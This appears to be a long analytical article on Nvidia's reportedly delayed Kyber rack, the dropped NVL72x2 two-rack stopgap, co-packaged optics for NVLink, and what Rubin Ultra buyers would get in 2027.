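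Huang's resignation as chief executive became public on November 12. The board attributed it to personal conduct, so there is no reason to connect it with Kyber. Five days later, Nvidia published its quarterly results, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and now also interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track", according to Nvidia. This is slightly stronger than "intact", because "on track" implies that the dates still hold, but she again did not name a rack.

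Nvidia gave dates for its GPUs on the earnings call. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, writes that the roadmap is set through Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. These years match those in Huang's March 2025 presentation, so Nvidia has not publicly postponed the Rubin Ultra chip, and SemiAnalysis never said it would.

Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for its 2028 financial year from 70% to about 75%. That year runs from early 2027 to early 2028, so it includes the period when Kyber was supposed to go on sale. The higher forecast is still compatible with a delay, because in the SemiAnalysis account, customers who can't get Kyber buy more Oberon racks, and Nvidia's revenue could grow just as fast. Kerravala adds that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took, so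 Nvidia can evidently sell and deploy the older rack quickly.

Nvidia did not give a date for the Kyber rack, as distinct from the Rubin Ultra chip, in any of these statements. They don't rule out a launch in 2027, but they contain no commitment that a buyer could hold Nvidia to if the rack arrives in 2028.

Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, the satellite version of its Rubin rack, on December 1 at its GTC event in Washington. According to *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, Nvidia has adapted the rack to withstand radiation and to recover when a particle flips a bit in memory. Liquid loops carry the heat to radiators that unfold in space. 杨 stresses that Kyber Galaxy is a reference design and a joint project, and that no large orbital data centre is in commercial operation.

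Kyber Galaxy has very little bearing on the rack for Rubin Ultra. It is planned for use on satellites from 2027, and headlines that pair "Kyber" with "2027" could easily mislead readers into thinking the date applies to Kyber NVL144. The reuse of the name suggests that Nvidia hasn't abandoned Kyber, but SemiAnalysis never claimed that it had.

If a circuit board replaces the cables, a working version would show that Nvidia's suppliers can make such a board, at least for shorter distances. It wouldn't show that they can make Kyber's midplane cheaply or in the thousands, because a satellite programme can afford to discard many faulty boards.

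Another announcement at the same event was that Nvidia and Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, plan to combine their systems in ordinary data centres to run AI models faster. 杨 reports that they will start with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra racks and extend the work to Vera Rubin NVL72 in 2027. Choosing NVL72 is consistent with Oberon remaining Nvidia's main rack that year, but it would also make sense if Kyber were on time, because a joint product needs hardware that both companies can already test.

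## What was the NVL72x2 stopgap, and why was it reportedly cancelled?

NVL72x2 was a way to reach 144 GPUs without the Kyber midplane. Wallstreetcn, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia planned to stand two 72-GPU Oberon racks back to back and join them with copper NVLink into one scale-up domain. This would have given customers waiting for Kyber a domain of the same size, in racks that Nvidia's suppliers already knew how to build.

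Everything public about the design comes from the July thread. It was not among the Rubin Ultra systems Nvidia presented in March 2026, or in the list of expected configurations that Patel and colleagues published that month. The design may have been only a few months old when Nvidia dropped it.

### Why back to back?

Oberon's NVLink cables are on the left and right sides of the back of the rack, according to an Nvidia talk transcribed in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300 NVL*. If two racks stand back to back, each bundle of cables faces one on the other rack across a narrow gap.

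The published dimensions allow a rough estimate of how much copper this saves. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a presentation by an Nvidia mechanical engineer, shows ten compute trays at the top of the Blackwell rack, nine switch trays below them and eight more compute trays at the bottom. The trays are about 44.5 millimetres apart. Every GPU connects to every switch chip, so some cables must run from the top compute tray to the lowest switch tray, a distance of about 0.8 metres. To reach the same switch tray in a rack standing alongside, a cable would also have to cross the width of a rack, for a total of 1.4 metres. If the second rack stood behind the first, the cable would have to cross only the gap between them instead, for a total of one metre with a 20-centimetre gap.

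These figures leave out sideways runs within each rack. SemiAnalysis puts the reach of Rubin's copper backplane at a metre or more, so the back-to-back route might just work where the side-by-side route probably wouldn't. Even the 120 millimetres or so saved by spacing the trays more tightly improves the NVLink signal, according to Norton.

### What the join would need

Press accounts of the thread don't describe the wiring, so what follows is inferred from the Rubin version of Oberon and an earlier two-rack design.

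Two Rubin racks together contain 72 switch chips, as many as Kyber, so Nvidia could connect all 144 GPUs without adding switches. Each GPU would have one lane to every switch chip in both racks instead of two to every switch chip in its own, and data would still pass through only one switch. Half of each GPU's 72 lanes would run to the other rack, for a total of 5,184 pairs.

The existing cable cartridges end inside the rack, so Nvidia would have to design new ones. It would also have to choose between putting a connector in the middle of each cable between the racks, which weakens the signal, and attaching the cables permanently to both racks.

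The alternative is to connect switches to other switches. Nvidia designed such a system for Blackwell, called NVL36x2, with 36 GPUs in each of two adjacent racks. Half of each switch chip's capacity served the GPUs in its own rack, and the other half went through ports on the front to the other rack (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024, *GB200 Hardware Architecture*). The system needed 36 switch chips instead of the 18 in a single 72-GPU rack, and used about 10 kilowatts of extra power. It also needed 162 active copper cables, which contain chips that boost the signal. Data travelling between the racks passed through two switches, but Patel, Chu and Tseng expected the extra delay to be unnoticeable in training and slight in most inference.

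NVL72x2 would have twice as many GPUs in each rack as NVL36x2, and each Rubin GPU has twice the bandwidth of a Blackwell one. Joining the racks at full speed in the same way would therefore take 144 switch chips and as much cable capacity as 648 of the 2024 cables. Nvidia could use less hardware by providing less bandwidth between the racks than within them, but that would defeat part of the purpose of joining them.

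The back-to-back placement suggests that Nvidia intended to use the direct wiring. NVL36x2's cables plugged into the front, and each rack is about 1.07 metres deep, so the fronts of a back-to-back pair are more than two metres apart.

### What customers reportedly disliked

SemiAnalysis, as quoted by The Next Web, wrote that cloud providers and hyperscalers had objected to the "odd design and heavy operational burden". It named no customer, and no customer has publicly confirmed the objections. Nvidia did not mention NVL72x2 when it replied that its roadmap was intact.

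Some retellings are more specific. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia's largest customers balked at running two linked cabinets as one. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) adds that they thought it too expensive to operate. Neither cites a customer, so these are probably interpretations of SemiAnalysis' brief wording. SemiAnalysis could well have heard the complaints directly, since it says that all the major hyperscalers use its research, but outsiders can't verify this.

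Meta has already linked two racks, so that can't be the whole objection to NVL72x2. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) describes a Blackwell system that spreads 72 GPUs over two racks, with nine switch trays in each and NVLink cables between them. This design gave Meta 72 CPUs instead of the usual 36 and twice as much CPU memory. With separate cooling cabinets, it also fits in older halls built for air cooling. NVL72x2 would instead have offered a larger NVLink domain, which is worth less to customers whose software already runs well on 72 GPUs.

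Catalina also doesn't have NVL72x2's awkward layout. According to the 2024 SemiAnalysis report, Meta's variant connects horizontally to a neighbouring rack through the front ports, which leaves the backs of both racks free.

Nvidia may also have had its own reasons. According to an analysis by Ming-Chi Kuo, covered in TweakTown's *NVIDIA 'halting developing' of GB200 NVL36x2 AI servers*, it stopped developing NVL36x2 because building two different 72-GPU systems at once was too difficult. Yet NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* lists the two-rack version as a supported configuration, and ServerNews notes that Nvidia's partners eventually built it. A customer that badly wanted NVL72x2 might be able to revive it in the same way, although the new cable cartridges would make that harder.

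### Repairs behind the racks

SemiAnalysis doesn't explain in the quoted passage what the operational burden was, but documents about existing Oberon racks give a fair idea of where it could come from.

Most routine work is done from the front and would be no harder than before. Trays slide out from the front, and Lenovo says technicians can replace the power supplies of its Blackwell Ultra rack from there while the rack is running. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* has chapters on replacing power supplies, power-shelf management modules and cache drives, but none on replacing the cable cartridges, which suggests that Nvidia doesn't expect customers to do that themselves.

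Technicians do have to reach the cartridges, though, and those in the first Blackwell racks were unreliable. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, expect Rubin to go more smoothly because Nvidia has since worked hard to fix the problems. In NVL72x2, a technician would have to reach the cartridges through the gap between the racks or pull the racks apart. The gap would also contain thousands of connections of a kind never used in production.

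Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure*, written for an earlier generation of servers, recommends cabinets 800 millimetres wide instead of the minimum 600, partly to give technicians room at the rear.

### Air, water and power

Data centres normally arrange racks in rows to create alternating cold and hot aisles, as NVIDIA's *Cooling and Airflow Optimization* explains. Fans draw cool air in at the front and blow warm air out at the back. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (Young, 2025) shows a floor plan for Blackwell Ultra racks with two rows and a hot aisle between them. Racks in opposite rows have their backs to each other but are too far apart for passive copper, so building NVL72x2 would mean closing the aisle.

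The warm air would then have almost no room to escape. Lenovo's Blackwell Ultra rack has 18 kilowatts of air cooling and 118 of liquid cooling, so two racks would blow 36 kilowatts of heat into the gap. Removing that heat takes about two cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius. If other racks stood on both sides, the air would have to leave through the top. With a 20-centimetre gap, it would come out at about 60 kilometres an hour.

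This objection gets weaker with each generation. According to Young, air removes 20% of the heat from the first Blackwell racks and 13% from Blackwell Ultra racks. If Rubin Ultra racks use liquid for nearly all their cooling, as Nvidia plans for Kyber, two of them could stand much closer together.

Liquid cooling adds another difficulty because the coolant manifolds (the vertical pipes that feed the trays) and the busbar are also at the back. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* describes the trays connecting to power, coolant and NVLink there as they slide in. In a back-to-back pair, a leaking manifold would be next to the other rack's busbar and cables. Engineers could bring in the hoses and power feeds from above, but the joints in the gap between the racks would still be hard to inspect.

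NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* calls for data centres with "concurrent maintainability", meaning staff can service any part of the power or cooling supply without shutting down the computers. A pair of racks with their connections sealed between them would make that harder. The pair would also need about 450 kilowatts if each rack used as much power as today's Rubin rack.

### Floor space, moving and faults

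A back-to-back pair would be at least 2.1 metres deep, with a cold aisle on each side. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* says the network ports are at the front of the rack so that they face the cold aisle. The machine's network cables would therefore be split evenly between the two aisles, and a technician checking both halves would have to walk around the end of the row. An operator could design a new hall for this, but that would be a lot of trouble for a stopgap that Kyber was meant to replace.

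Installing the racks would also take more care. A single Blackwell rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar, and its rear connectors can shift slightly so that each tray lines up as it goes in. Lining up two loaded racks to join thousands of pairs would be harder, especially on an uneven floor. Slack in the cables would help but would use up some of the length that the back-to-back placement saves. Replacing one rack would mean disconnecting it from the other, then realigning and retesting both racks.

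Meta's rules for coolant leaks show how often this might matter. According to Arnold and Bowman, a small leak inside a tray leads to a tray swap without interruption, and a larger one puts the tray on standby first. If the rack's manifold leaks, the control system turns off both power and coolant, and staff then diagnose the fault or send the whole rack back.

If this happened to one half of an NVL72x2 with direct wiring, the GPUs in the other half would lose half of their NVLink bandwidth, because half of their lanes end at switches in the rack that is off. They could still run smaller jobs at reduced speed. A repair to the cables between the racks could take all 144 GPUs out of service. With two separate Oberon racks, one can run at full speed while the other is under repair.

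Access to the back of the racks is the better explanation for why customers would refuse NVL72x2 but accept Kyber, which doesn't need a second rack behind it. Larger domains also break more often. If each NVL72x2 rack were out of service 2% of the time, independently of the other, a job that needed both could run only about 96% of the time. But the number of GPUs at risk can't explain the difference, because Kyber also puts 144 GPUs in one domain, and a midplane repair would stop all of them.

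### NVL288, two Kyber racks side by side

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis described an unannounced 288-GPU concept called NVL288. It would also join two racks with copper, using a backplane that runs between two complete Kyber racks placed side by side.

| | NVL36x2 | NVL72x2 | NVL288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | Two half-filled Oberon racks | Two Oberon racks | Two Kyber racks |
| Placement | Side by side | Back to back | Side by side |
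| GPUs | 72 | 144 | 288 |
| Copper between the racks | 162 active cables | About 5,184 pairs (inferred, direct wiring) | Up to 20,736 pairs |
| Needs the Kyber midplane | No | No | Yes |

The upper limit of 20,736 pairs is 288 GPUs times 72 pairs each. If each GPU sent half its lanes to the other rack, as in the direct wiring for NVL72x2, only 10,368 pairs would have to cross.

Unlike NVL72x2, NVL288 would also need either a switch chip with more than 144 lanes or a network with shared links. Patel and colleagues suggest a "dragonfly-like" network, in which GPUs within a group have plenty of bandwidth but share fewer links to other groups. This would need fewer cables but slow traffic between the racks when many GPUs used those links at once.

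Neither option would help with Kyber's delay. Each of the two racks would still contain two midplanes, so every NVL288 would need four that work. Signals between the racks would have to cross the extra cables as well as a midplane, which leaves less room for signal loss in the midplane itself. Nvidia would therefore need a working Kyber rack before it could build NVL288. Without NVL72x2, it has no known all-copper design that would give Rubin Ultra a domain of more than 72 GPUs and avoid the midplane.

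## Could optical links take the midplane's place?

Light weakens so little in glass fibre that the distance between racks hardly matters. With optical NVLink, Nvidia could build a large domain from several ordinary racks instead of packing 144 GPUs around two difficult circuit boards. In March 2026 it announced such a system for Rubin Ultra, called NVL576. But volume production looks unlikely before 2028, and the first optical links will connect racks to one another, while the links inside each rack will still be copper.

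### Where the signal becomes light

Every optical link starts with an electrical signal from a chip. A laser supplies steady light, a modulator varies the light to encode the data, and a photodetector at the other end turns the light back into an electrical signal. The main difference between pluggable and co-packaged optics is how far the electrical signal travels from the chip to the modulator.

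A pluggable transceiver fits into a socket on the front panel, typically 15 to 30 centimetres from the chip. The signal degrades so much over that distance that the transceiver needs a processor to restore it, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, another SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). With co-packaged optics (CPO), the modulators and photodetectors sit beside the chip in a small unit called an optical engine. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres, so the link doesn't need that processor and the chip can use a weaker transmitter.

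This saves a lot of power. The same report puts a transceiver at 16 to 17 watts for 800 gigabits a second, compared with 4 to 5 watts for the engines and lasers in Nvidia's first CPO switch. Meta reported similar figures for a Broadcom switch, with 15 watts for a transceiver and 5.4 watts for CPO. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda* puts the power use of a whole switch at about 7 kilowatts with transceivers and 3.95 kilowatts with CPO.

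The cost advantage is less certain. SemiAnalysis estimates that the engines and lasers for a 144-port Nvidia switch cost $35,000 to $40,000, about half the $72,000 for equivalent transceivers. But customers can choose among competing transceiver makers, while the engines come built into Nvidia's switch. If Nvidia took a 60% gross margin on them, the buyer would pay $80,000 to $90,000.

Repairs are also harder. A technician can pull out a failed transceiver and plug in another, but a failed optical engine may require replacing the whole switch. Nvidia reduces this risk by keeping the lasers in separate modules, and it advertises up to 15 times higher reliability. Lambda, a cloud company that uses the switches, measured a median temperature of 36 degrees Celsius in the co-packaged optics and 51 in pluggable ones (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics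 switches*). Cooler parts generally last longer, but testing Nvidia's reliability figure will take years of use.

In January, Patel and colleagues expected cloud companies to adopt CPO slowly in the scale-out network, where it would save at most 7% of a cluster's cost and 4% of its power. They considered NVLink a better use for it. NVLink carries nine times as much data as the scale-out network, so the same saving per gigabit would reduce total cost or power by far more.

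### What a second tier of switches adds

NVL576, a name Nvidia first gave to Kyber, would combine eight Oberon racks of Rubin Ultra GPUs into one NVLink domain. Copper would still connect the GPUs to switches in their own rack, and optical links would connect those switches to a second tier of switches that passes data between racks.

Kyber's switch chips have just enough lanes to reach 144 GPUs, so they can't connect 576 directly. In a two-tier network, each first-tier chip uses half its lanes for GPUs and half for the second tier.

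Neither Nvidia nor SemiAnalysis has published the number of switches in NVL576, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that GPUs can communicate between racks at full speed. The 576 GPUs have 41,472 lanes in total. The first tier of switches needs 41,472 lanes to connect to the GPUs and another 41,472 to connect to the second tier, which needs the same number on its side. That makes 124,416 lanes, or 864 switch chips.

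| | Kyber NVL144 | NVL576 at full speed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 144 | 576 |
| Tiers of switches | 1 | 2 |
| Switch chips with 144 lanes | 72 | 864 |
| Switch chips per GPU | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Switches between two GPUs | 1 | 1 within a rack, 3 between racks |
| Links | Copper | Copper within racks, optical between them |

NVL576 would therefore need three times as many switch chips per GPU as Kyber. It would also need new switch trays, because the 36 chips in today's Rubin rack use all their lanes for GPUs. If Nvidia doubles the capacity of its next switch chip, as SemiAnalysis believes it will, 36 chips per rack would be exactly enough for the GPUs and the optical links. The second tier would then need 144 of the larger chips, presumably in racks of their own.

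The extra delay should be tolerable. If each switch takes 0.3 microseconds and 20 metres of fibre adds another 0.1, a transfer between racks would take about 0.7 microseconds longer than one within a rack. Over the 116 exchanges that DeepSeek-R1 needs for each token, that adds about 0.08 milliseconds, compared with nearly 0.7 milliseconds over the scale-out network. Congestion could add more, since several GPUs may send data through the same link between the tiers at once.

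### Why plug-in optics cost too much

Nvidia has already built an internal prototype of this network with Blackwell GPUs, called Polyphe, which it describes as fully functional. Patel and colleagues say it uses pluggable transceivers, the parts that made the similar Blackwell concept uneconomic.

At full speed, each Rubin Ultra GPU would need 14.4 terabits a second between the two tiers. With scale-out optics, that would take 18 transceivers of 1.6 terabits a second each, nine at each end. They would cost about $18,000 per GPU at SemiAnalysis' assumed price of $1,000 per transceiver. They would also use nearly 600 watts per GPU, about a fifth of the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU that a Rubin rack needs in total. For all 576 GPUs, the transceivers would cost $10.4 million and use about 340 kilowatts.

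With CPO, the same links would use about 160 watts per GPU, or 93 kilowatts in total. Nvidia could also provide less bandwidth between racks than within them, which would save on optics and switches but slow down any job that spreads its experts across the whole system.

Nvidia says only that NVL576 will have "direct optical connections", without specifying the kind. SemiAnalysis considers CPO much more likely. So Polyphe shows that the two-tier network works, but not that Nvidia can manufacture affordable optics for it.

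### What is holding up co-packaged optics?

In March, SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to make NVL576 only in small numbers, for testing. In its July thread, quoted by Wallstreetcn, it said problems with CPO would probably delay the system or limit it to small volumes. According to Longport, the firm had told clients in June that these problems were the yield when connecting optical engines, the difficulty of integrating the engines with the switch chip, and cost.

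The best public figure for yield is about 95%, which the June report described as optimistic. Longport's summary doesn't explain what the percentage measures. A first-tier switch chip in NVL576 would need about nine engines. If the 95% applies to each engine separately, the chance that all nine work would be 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 99% per engine, it would be 91%. A manufacturer that can replace a bad engine would waste fewer switches, but it would still spend time on testing and repairs.

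Manufacturing capacity is also limited. TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) says few suppliers can make optical engines in volume, and that CPO competes with AI processors for the same advanced packaging lines. One full-speed NVL576 would need 5,184 optical engines at 3.2 terabits per second each, the size SemiAnalysis expects in Nvidia's later CPO switches.

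SemiAnalysis concluded that CPO would be introduced on a large scale in scale-up networks in 2029, according to GMT8 Press' *the landing time of 800VDC and CPO will be delayed* (2026). Morgan Stanley disputed SemiAnalysis' forecast about 800-volt power that same week but agreed about optics. *NPO, Riding the Wind* (Li, 2026) reports that the bank expected worldwide shipments of 6 to 7 million optical engines in 2027, while the market expected 20 to 30 million.

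Nvidia's comments at the Computex trade show in June only seemed to contradict this. In an interview published by Kim as *Nvidia Executive Is Bullish on CPO Rollout, Seemingly Refuting SemiAnalysis Narrative*, Nvidia's head of networking, Gilad Shainer, said CPO production would ramp up in the second half of 2026, referring to scale-out switches. Shainer said CPO for scale-up would start with Feynman, the generation due in 2028. SemiAnalysis also expects production-ready optical NVLink switches in that generation. If both are right, any CPO in a Rubin Ultra NVL576 would be an early version, which fits the forecast of a test system.

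### Progress since the summer

Shainer's forecast for scale-out switches has held up. In November, Lambda announced it was using Nvidia's CPO switches to connect more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec. In Lambda's tests, the switches matched the throughput of pluggable optics, with 3.8% less delay within a rack and 10.1% less in the largest configuration. Rojas reports that Lambda and Nvidia call the Quebec installation the first large production deployment of CPO.

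This is good evidence that Nvidia can manufacture and operate optical engines, but it doesn't test optical NVLink. The GPUs in Quebec still use copper NVLink inside 72-GPU racks, and the optical switches carry only the slower traffic between those racks.

Laser makers have given the clearest schedule for NVLink-type connections. Lumentum told investors in August that demand for its CPO lasers would rise in the second half of 2027, before customers deployed scale-up systems in 2028. It had also received its first order for complete laser modules, due by the second half of 2027, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Optics Partners Say Co Packaged Optics Rollout Remains on Track* reports that Coherent, a competitor, expected its first scale-up revenue in 2027.

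Both companies have reason to be optimistic, since they sell the parts and Nvidia has invested $2 billion in each, so orders are better evidence than their forecasts. In November, Lumentum announced a second major customer design with more than $5 billion in purchase commitments, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026). The announcement covers both CPO and near-packaged optics, in which the optical engine sits on the circuit board next to the chip's package.

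Lumentum's dates are about a year earlier than SemiAnalysis', but the two may be describing different stages. Customers could install their first systems in 2028 and large numbers in 2029. Both schedules are too late for a buyer who wants a Rubin Ultra domain of more than 72 GPUs in 2027.

Rivals are working to a similar timetable. In January, Patel and colleagues expected Amazon to connect its Trainium 4 chips with optical scale-up links from Celestial AI. They thought this would account for most of the $1 billion in yearly sales that Celestial hoped to reach by the end of 2028. TrendForce says Google is developing its own optical components.

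### Why not use optics inside Kyber?

Replacing Kyber's midplanes with fibre would be a bigger change than linking Oberon racks. In NVL576, only the switches need optics. To connect GPUs to switches by fibre, Nvidia would have to add optical engines to the GPUs as well.

Pluggable transceivers wouldn't fit. A compute tray or blade with four Rubin-generation GPUs would need 36 of them at 1.6 terabits per second each, and Nvidia's one-unit Ethernet trays have room for only 32 across the front. Even if they fit, the transceivers at both ends of the links would add about 86 kilowatts to a Kyber rack's power draw.

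With CPO, the optics would need only about 23 kilowatts, a small part of the 450 to 660 kilowatts that Kyber might use. Manufacturing is the greater difficulty. A switch chip with all its lanes on fibre would need about 18 optical engines, so if each engine had a 95% yield, only about 40% of the chips would have no faulty engines. The GPUs would also need new packages, and a bad optical connection could ruin a package that already contains finished processors and expensive memory. Nvidia would have to design and test all this for a GPU it plans to sell in 2027.

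Near-packaged optics would avoid some of that risk, because a manufacturer can attach the engines without touching the GPU package. Lumentum says most of its customers see this as an intermediate step towards CPO, and that even its largest CPO customer is considering it for some uses. Lumentum expects large shipments of lasers for these designs to begin in the second half of 2027, so this option would probably also come too late for Kyber to ship on time.

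Lumentum told investors that the first phase of optical scale-up links would run between racks. Nvidia's more ambitious designs are still in the laboratory. In October, it showed a prototype with optical engines on the silicon base that carries the processors, which would shorten the electrical path further. Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer* reports that Nvidia gave no date for a product.

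### NVL1152 and the copper inside it

For Feynman, Nvidia plans to join eight Kyber racks into a domain of 1,152 GPUs, called NVL1152. Nvidia wrote in a March blog post that optical links will connect the racks, as in NVL576. But Huang told financial analysts the same week that NVL1152 would be "all CPO", which suggests fibre inside the racks too.

Patel and colleagues think copper is more likely than optics to connect the GPUs to the first switches. They say this was still Nvidia's working plan in March, because ease of manufacturing, cost and reliability all favoured copper over CPO. They warn that the plan could easily change, since the product was years away.

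An NVL1152 built like today's Kyber design, with copper inside the racks, would need 16 working midplanes, two for each rack, so Nvidia would have to solve the present manufacturing problem before it could build it. If fibre carries all the NVLink traffic, Nvidia could remove the thousands of high-speed traces from the midplane, or perhaps do without the board. It would still need Kyber's blades, cooling and 800-volt power.

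A delay to Kyber would also take away Nvidia's chance to gain experience with single racks before connecting eight. Under the March plan, it would have sold single Kyber racks with Rubin Ultra in 2027. If the first Kyber arrives in 2028, Nvidia could be introducing the rack and the optical network at about the same time. It could avoid this by linking Oberon racks of Feynman GPUs instead, since NVL576 already uses that layout, but it hasn't announced such a system.

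## What would buyers get in 2027 if Kyber slips to 2028?

If SemiAnalysis is right, companies that buy Rubin Ultra in 2027 will get it in Oberon racks with 72 GPUs in each scale-up domain, the same number as in the Rubin racks on sale now. Nvidia has not confirmed the delay, and it could still ship Kyber on time or deliver a few racks in late 2027.

If Kyber slips, buyers would still have the smaller Oberon version of Rubin Ultra, which Patel and colleagues had already listed alongside the Kyber version in March 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that a delay would not affect racks with ordinary Rubin GPUs, because those racks don't use the midplane.

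SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to fill the gap by selling more Oberon racks. The Decoder calls them "Oberon-Rubin racks", which could mean racks with either Rubin or Rubin Ultra GPUs. Buyers in late 2027 may therefore have to choose between more Rubin GPUs and the new Rubin Ultra. The two are now more similar than Nvidia first planned, because it has reportedly halved the Rubin Ultra chip.

### Why Rubin Ultra reportedly lost two of its four dies

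Nvidia's original Rubin Ultra package had four maximum-size dies and 16 stacks of memory. Zuhair relays a report from the Taiwanese outlet Ctee that Nvidia would return to two dies, as in Rubin (*NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*). The four-die package risked warping under heat and mechanical stress, which would have lowered the yield.

Larger packages warp more. For the same curvature, a package twice as long bows four times as far, so connections near the edges may fail to meet. Larger packages also have more parts that could be attached incorrectly. If each die and memory stack had a 99% chance of being attached correctly (an invented figure), 82% of packages with 20 parts would be good, compared with 90% of packages with ten. Each failed 20-part package would also waste twice as much silicon and memory.

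Reports differ on how much performance buyers would lose with the two-die version. SemiAnalysis says it delivers about half as much as the four-die version. Zuhair writes that compute won't fall at all, because Nvidia will place two-die packages next to each other on the board in a "2+2" arrangement.

SemiAnalysis compares one package with another and assumes that each die performs as originally planned. Zuhair's claim is about total compute and holds only if Nvidia uses twice as many packages. To keep the original plan's 576 dies, a Kyber rack would need 288 two-die packages, or eight on each of its 36 blades, but the blade Nvidia showed in March had room for four.

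Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors* also reports that performance will stay the same, but describes the 2+2 arrangement as four GPUs per Kyber server. At two dies per GPU, that makes eight dies per blade and 288 per rack, half the original number. Zuhair gives only four dies per blade, which would make the total even smaller.

The mistake may come from comparing blades instead of racks. The 2025 prototype probably had two four-die packages on each blade, which contain as many dies as four two-die packages. But the prototype had 72 blades, and the 2026 rack has 36.

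Doubling the number of packages would also make the midplane harder to build. If each of 288 packages kept its 72 differential pairs, the two boards would have to carry 20,736 pairs instead of 10,368. Nvidia could avoid this by having two packages share one set of links, but that would halve each package's NVLink bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' figure is therefore safer for planning.

If the two-die package keeps the 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth planned for the four-die version, each die gets twice as much. Rubin Ultra would then have the same ratio of computing power to NVLink bandwidth as Rubin, so it should spend less of its time waiting for data than the four-die version would have.

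### Dies and memory in one domain

The change to the chip and the delay to the rack each halve the number of dies that can work together over NVLink:

- 144 packages of four dies, the original Kyber plan, make 576.
- 144 packages of two dies in Kyber make 288.
- 72 packages of two dies in Oberon make 144.

Memory falls in the same proportion, and could fall further. The original design had a terabyte per package, from 16 stacks of 64 gigabytes, each with 16 layers of memory chips. Mujtaba reports rumours that Nvidia will use 12 layers instead because the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix have yield problems with 16. Each stack would then hold 48 gigabytes. A two-die package probably has eight stacks, for a total of 512 gigabytes with 16 layers or 384 with 12.

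| System | Packages | Dies | Memory with 16 layers | Memory with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, four-die Rubin Ultra | 144 | 576 | 147 TB | 111 TB |
| Kyber, two-die Rubin Ultra | 144 | 288 | 74 TB | 55 TB |
| Oberon, four-die Rubin Ultra | 72 | 288 | 74 TB | 55 TB |
| Oberon, two-die Rubin Ultra | 72 | 144 | 37 TB | 28 TB |
| Oberon, Rubin (on sale now) | 72 | 144 | Not offered | 21 TB |

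The 147 terabytes match the figure that Tom's Hardware gave in 2025 for the original Kyber rack. The other Rubin Ultra totals are based on rumours and may be wrong.

The Kyber delay halves the number of dies per rack, and the switch to a two-die chip halves it again, which together cut the count from 576 to 144. Even if Kyber arrived on time, a rack with the two-die chip would have half the dies Nvidia announced in 2025. The chip change also affects customers who never wanted Kyber, because the Oberon version of Rubin Ultra would have had 288 dies with the four-die package.

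A Rubin Ultra rack in 2027 would have as many GPUs and dies as a Rubin rack in 2026. The clearest improvement would be in memory capacity, which would be a third higher than Rubin's if the stacks have 12 layers and 78% higher if they have 16. The memory should also be faster, because Rubin Ultra uses HBM4E, the successor to Rubin's HBM4. A buyer who doesn't need the extra memory might do better to order more Rubin racks early in 2027 than to wait for Rubin Ultra.

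### Who would miss the larger domain?

Most customers could do the same work with more Oberon racks. Two of them contain as many GPUs as one Kyber, and an operator can run a separate copy of a model in each. The second copy takes up little memory. Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so an extra copy would use about 5% of the 55 terabytes in two Rubin Ultra racks with 12-layer memory.

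Customers who run smaller models or process large batches would lose little, as would most who train models on thousands of GPUs. Companies that serve very large mixture-of-experts models at high speed would lose the most. With Oberon, they would have to spread experts across no more than 72 GPUs or accept the delays of the network between racks.

Much larger models would have a memory problem too. A model with 30 trillion parameters, about ten times the size of Kimi K3, would need 30 terabytes at one byte per parameter. It wouldn't fit in a Rubin Ultra Oberon rack with 12-layer memory, but it would fit in a two-die Kyber rack with 25 terabytes left over for users' conversations. At four bits per parameter, the model would need 15 terabytes and would fit in the Oberon rack.

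Nvidia also has a product for fast responses that doesn't need Kyber. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip company Groq and hire most of its staff. Patel and colleagues describe the resulting product, a rack called LPX with 256 Groq chips, each with 500 megabytes of very fast memory. GPUs handle attention, the part of each layer that uses earlier parts of the conversation, and the Groq chips run the experts.

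The LPX rack's weakness is that it has only 128 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill about 22 of these racks. Tokens also travel between the GPUs and the Groq chips over Ethernet, which Patel and colleagues warn can become the bottleneck. LPX could help customers who can charge a high price for speed, but it isn't a general replacement for a larger NVLink domain.

### AMD's opening

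SemiAnalysis named AMD's MI500X as one of two products that could benefit from a Kyber delay. AMD's current rack, Helios, is already shipping and has 72 MI455X GPUs, the same domain size as Oberon. According to AMD, it has 31 terabytes of memory and 260 terabytes a second of bandwidth between its GPUs. That is 50% more memory than the Rubin rack has, and the same bandwidth. A Rubin Ultra rack with 12-layer memory would have slightly less memory than Helios.

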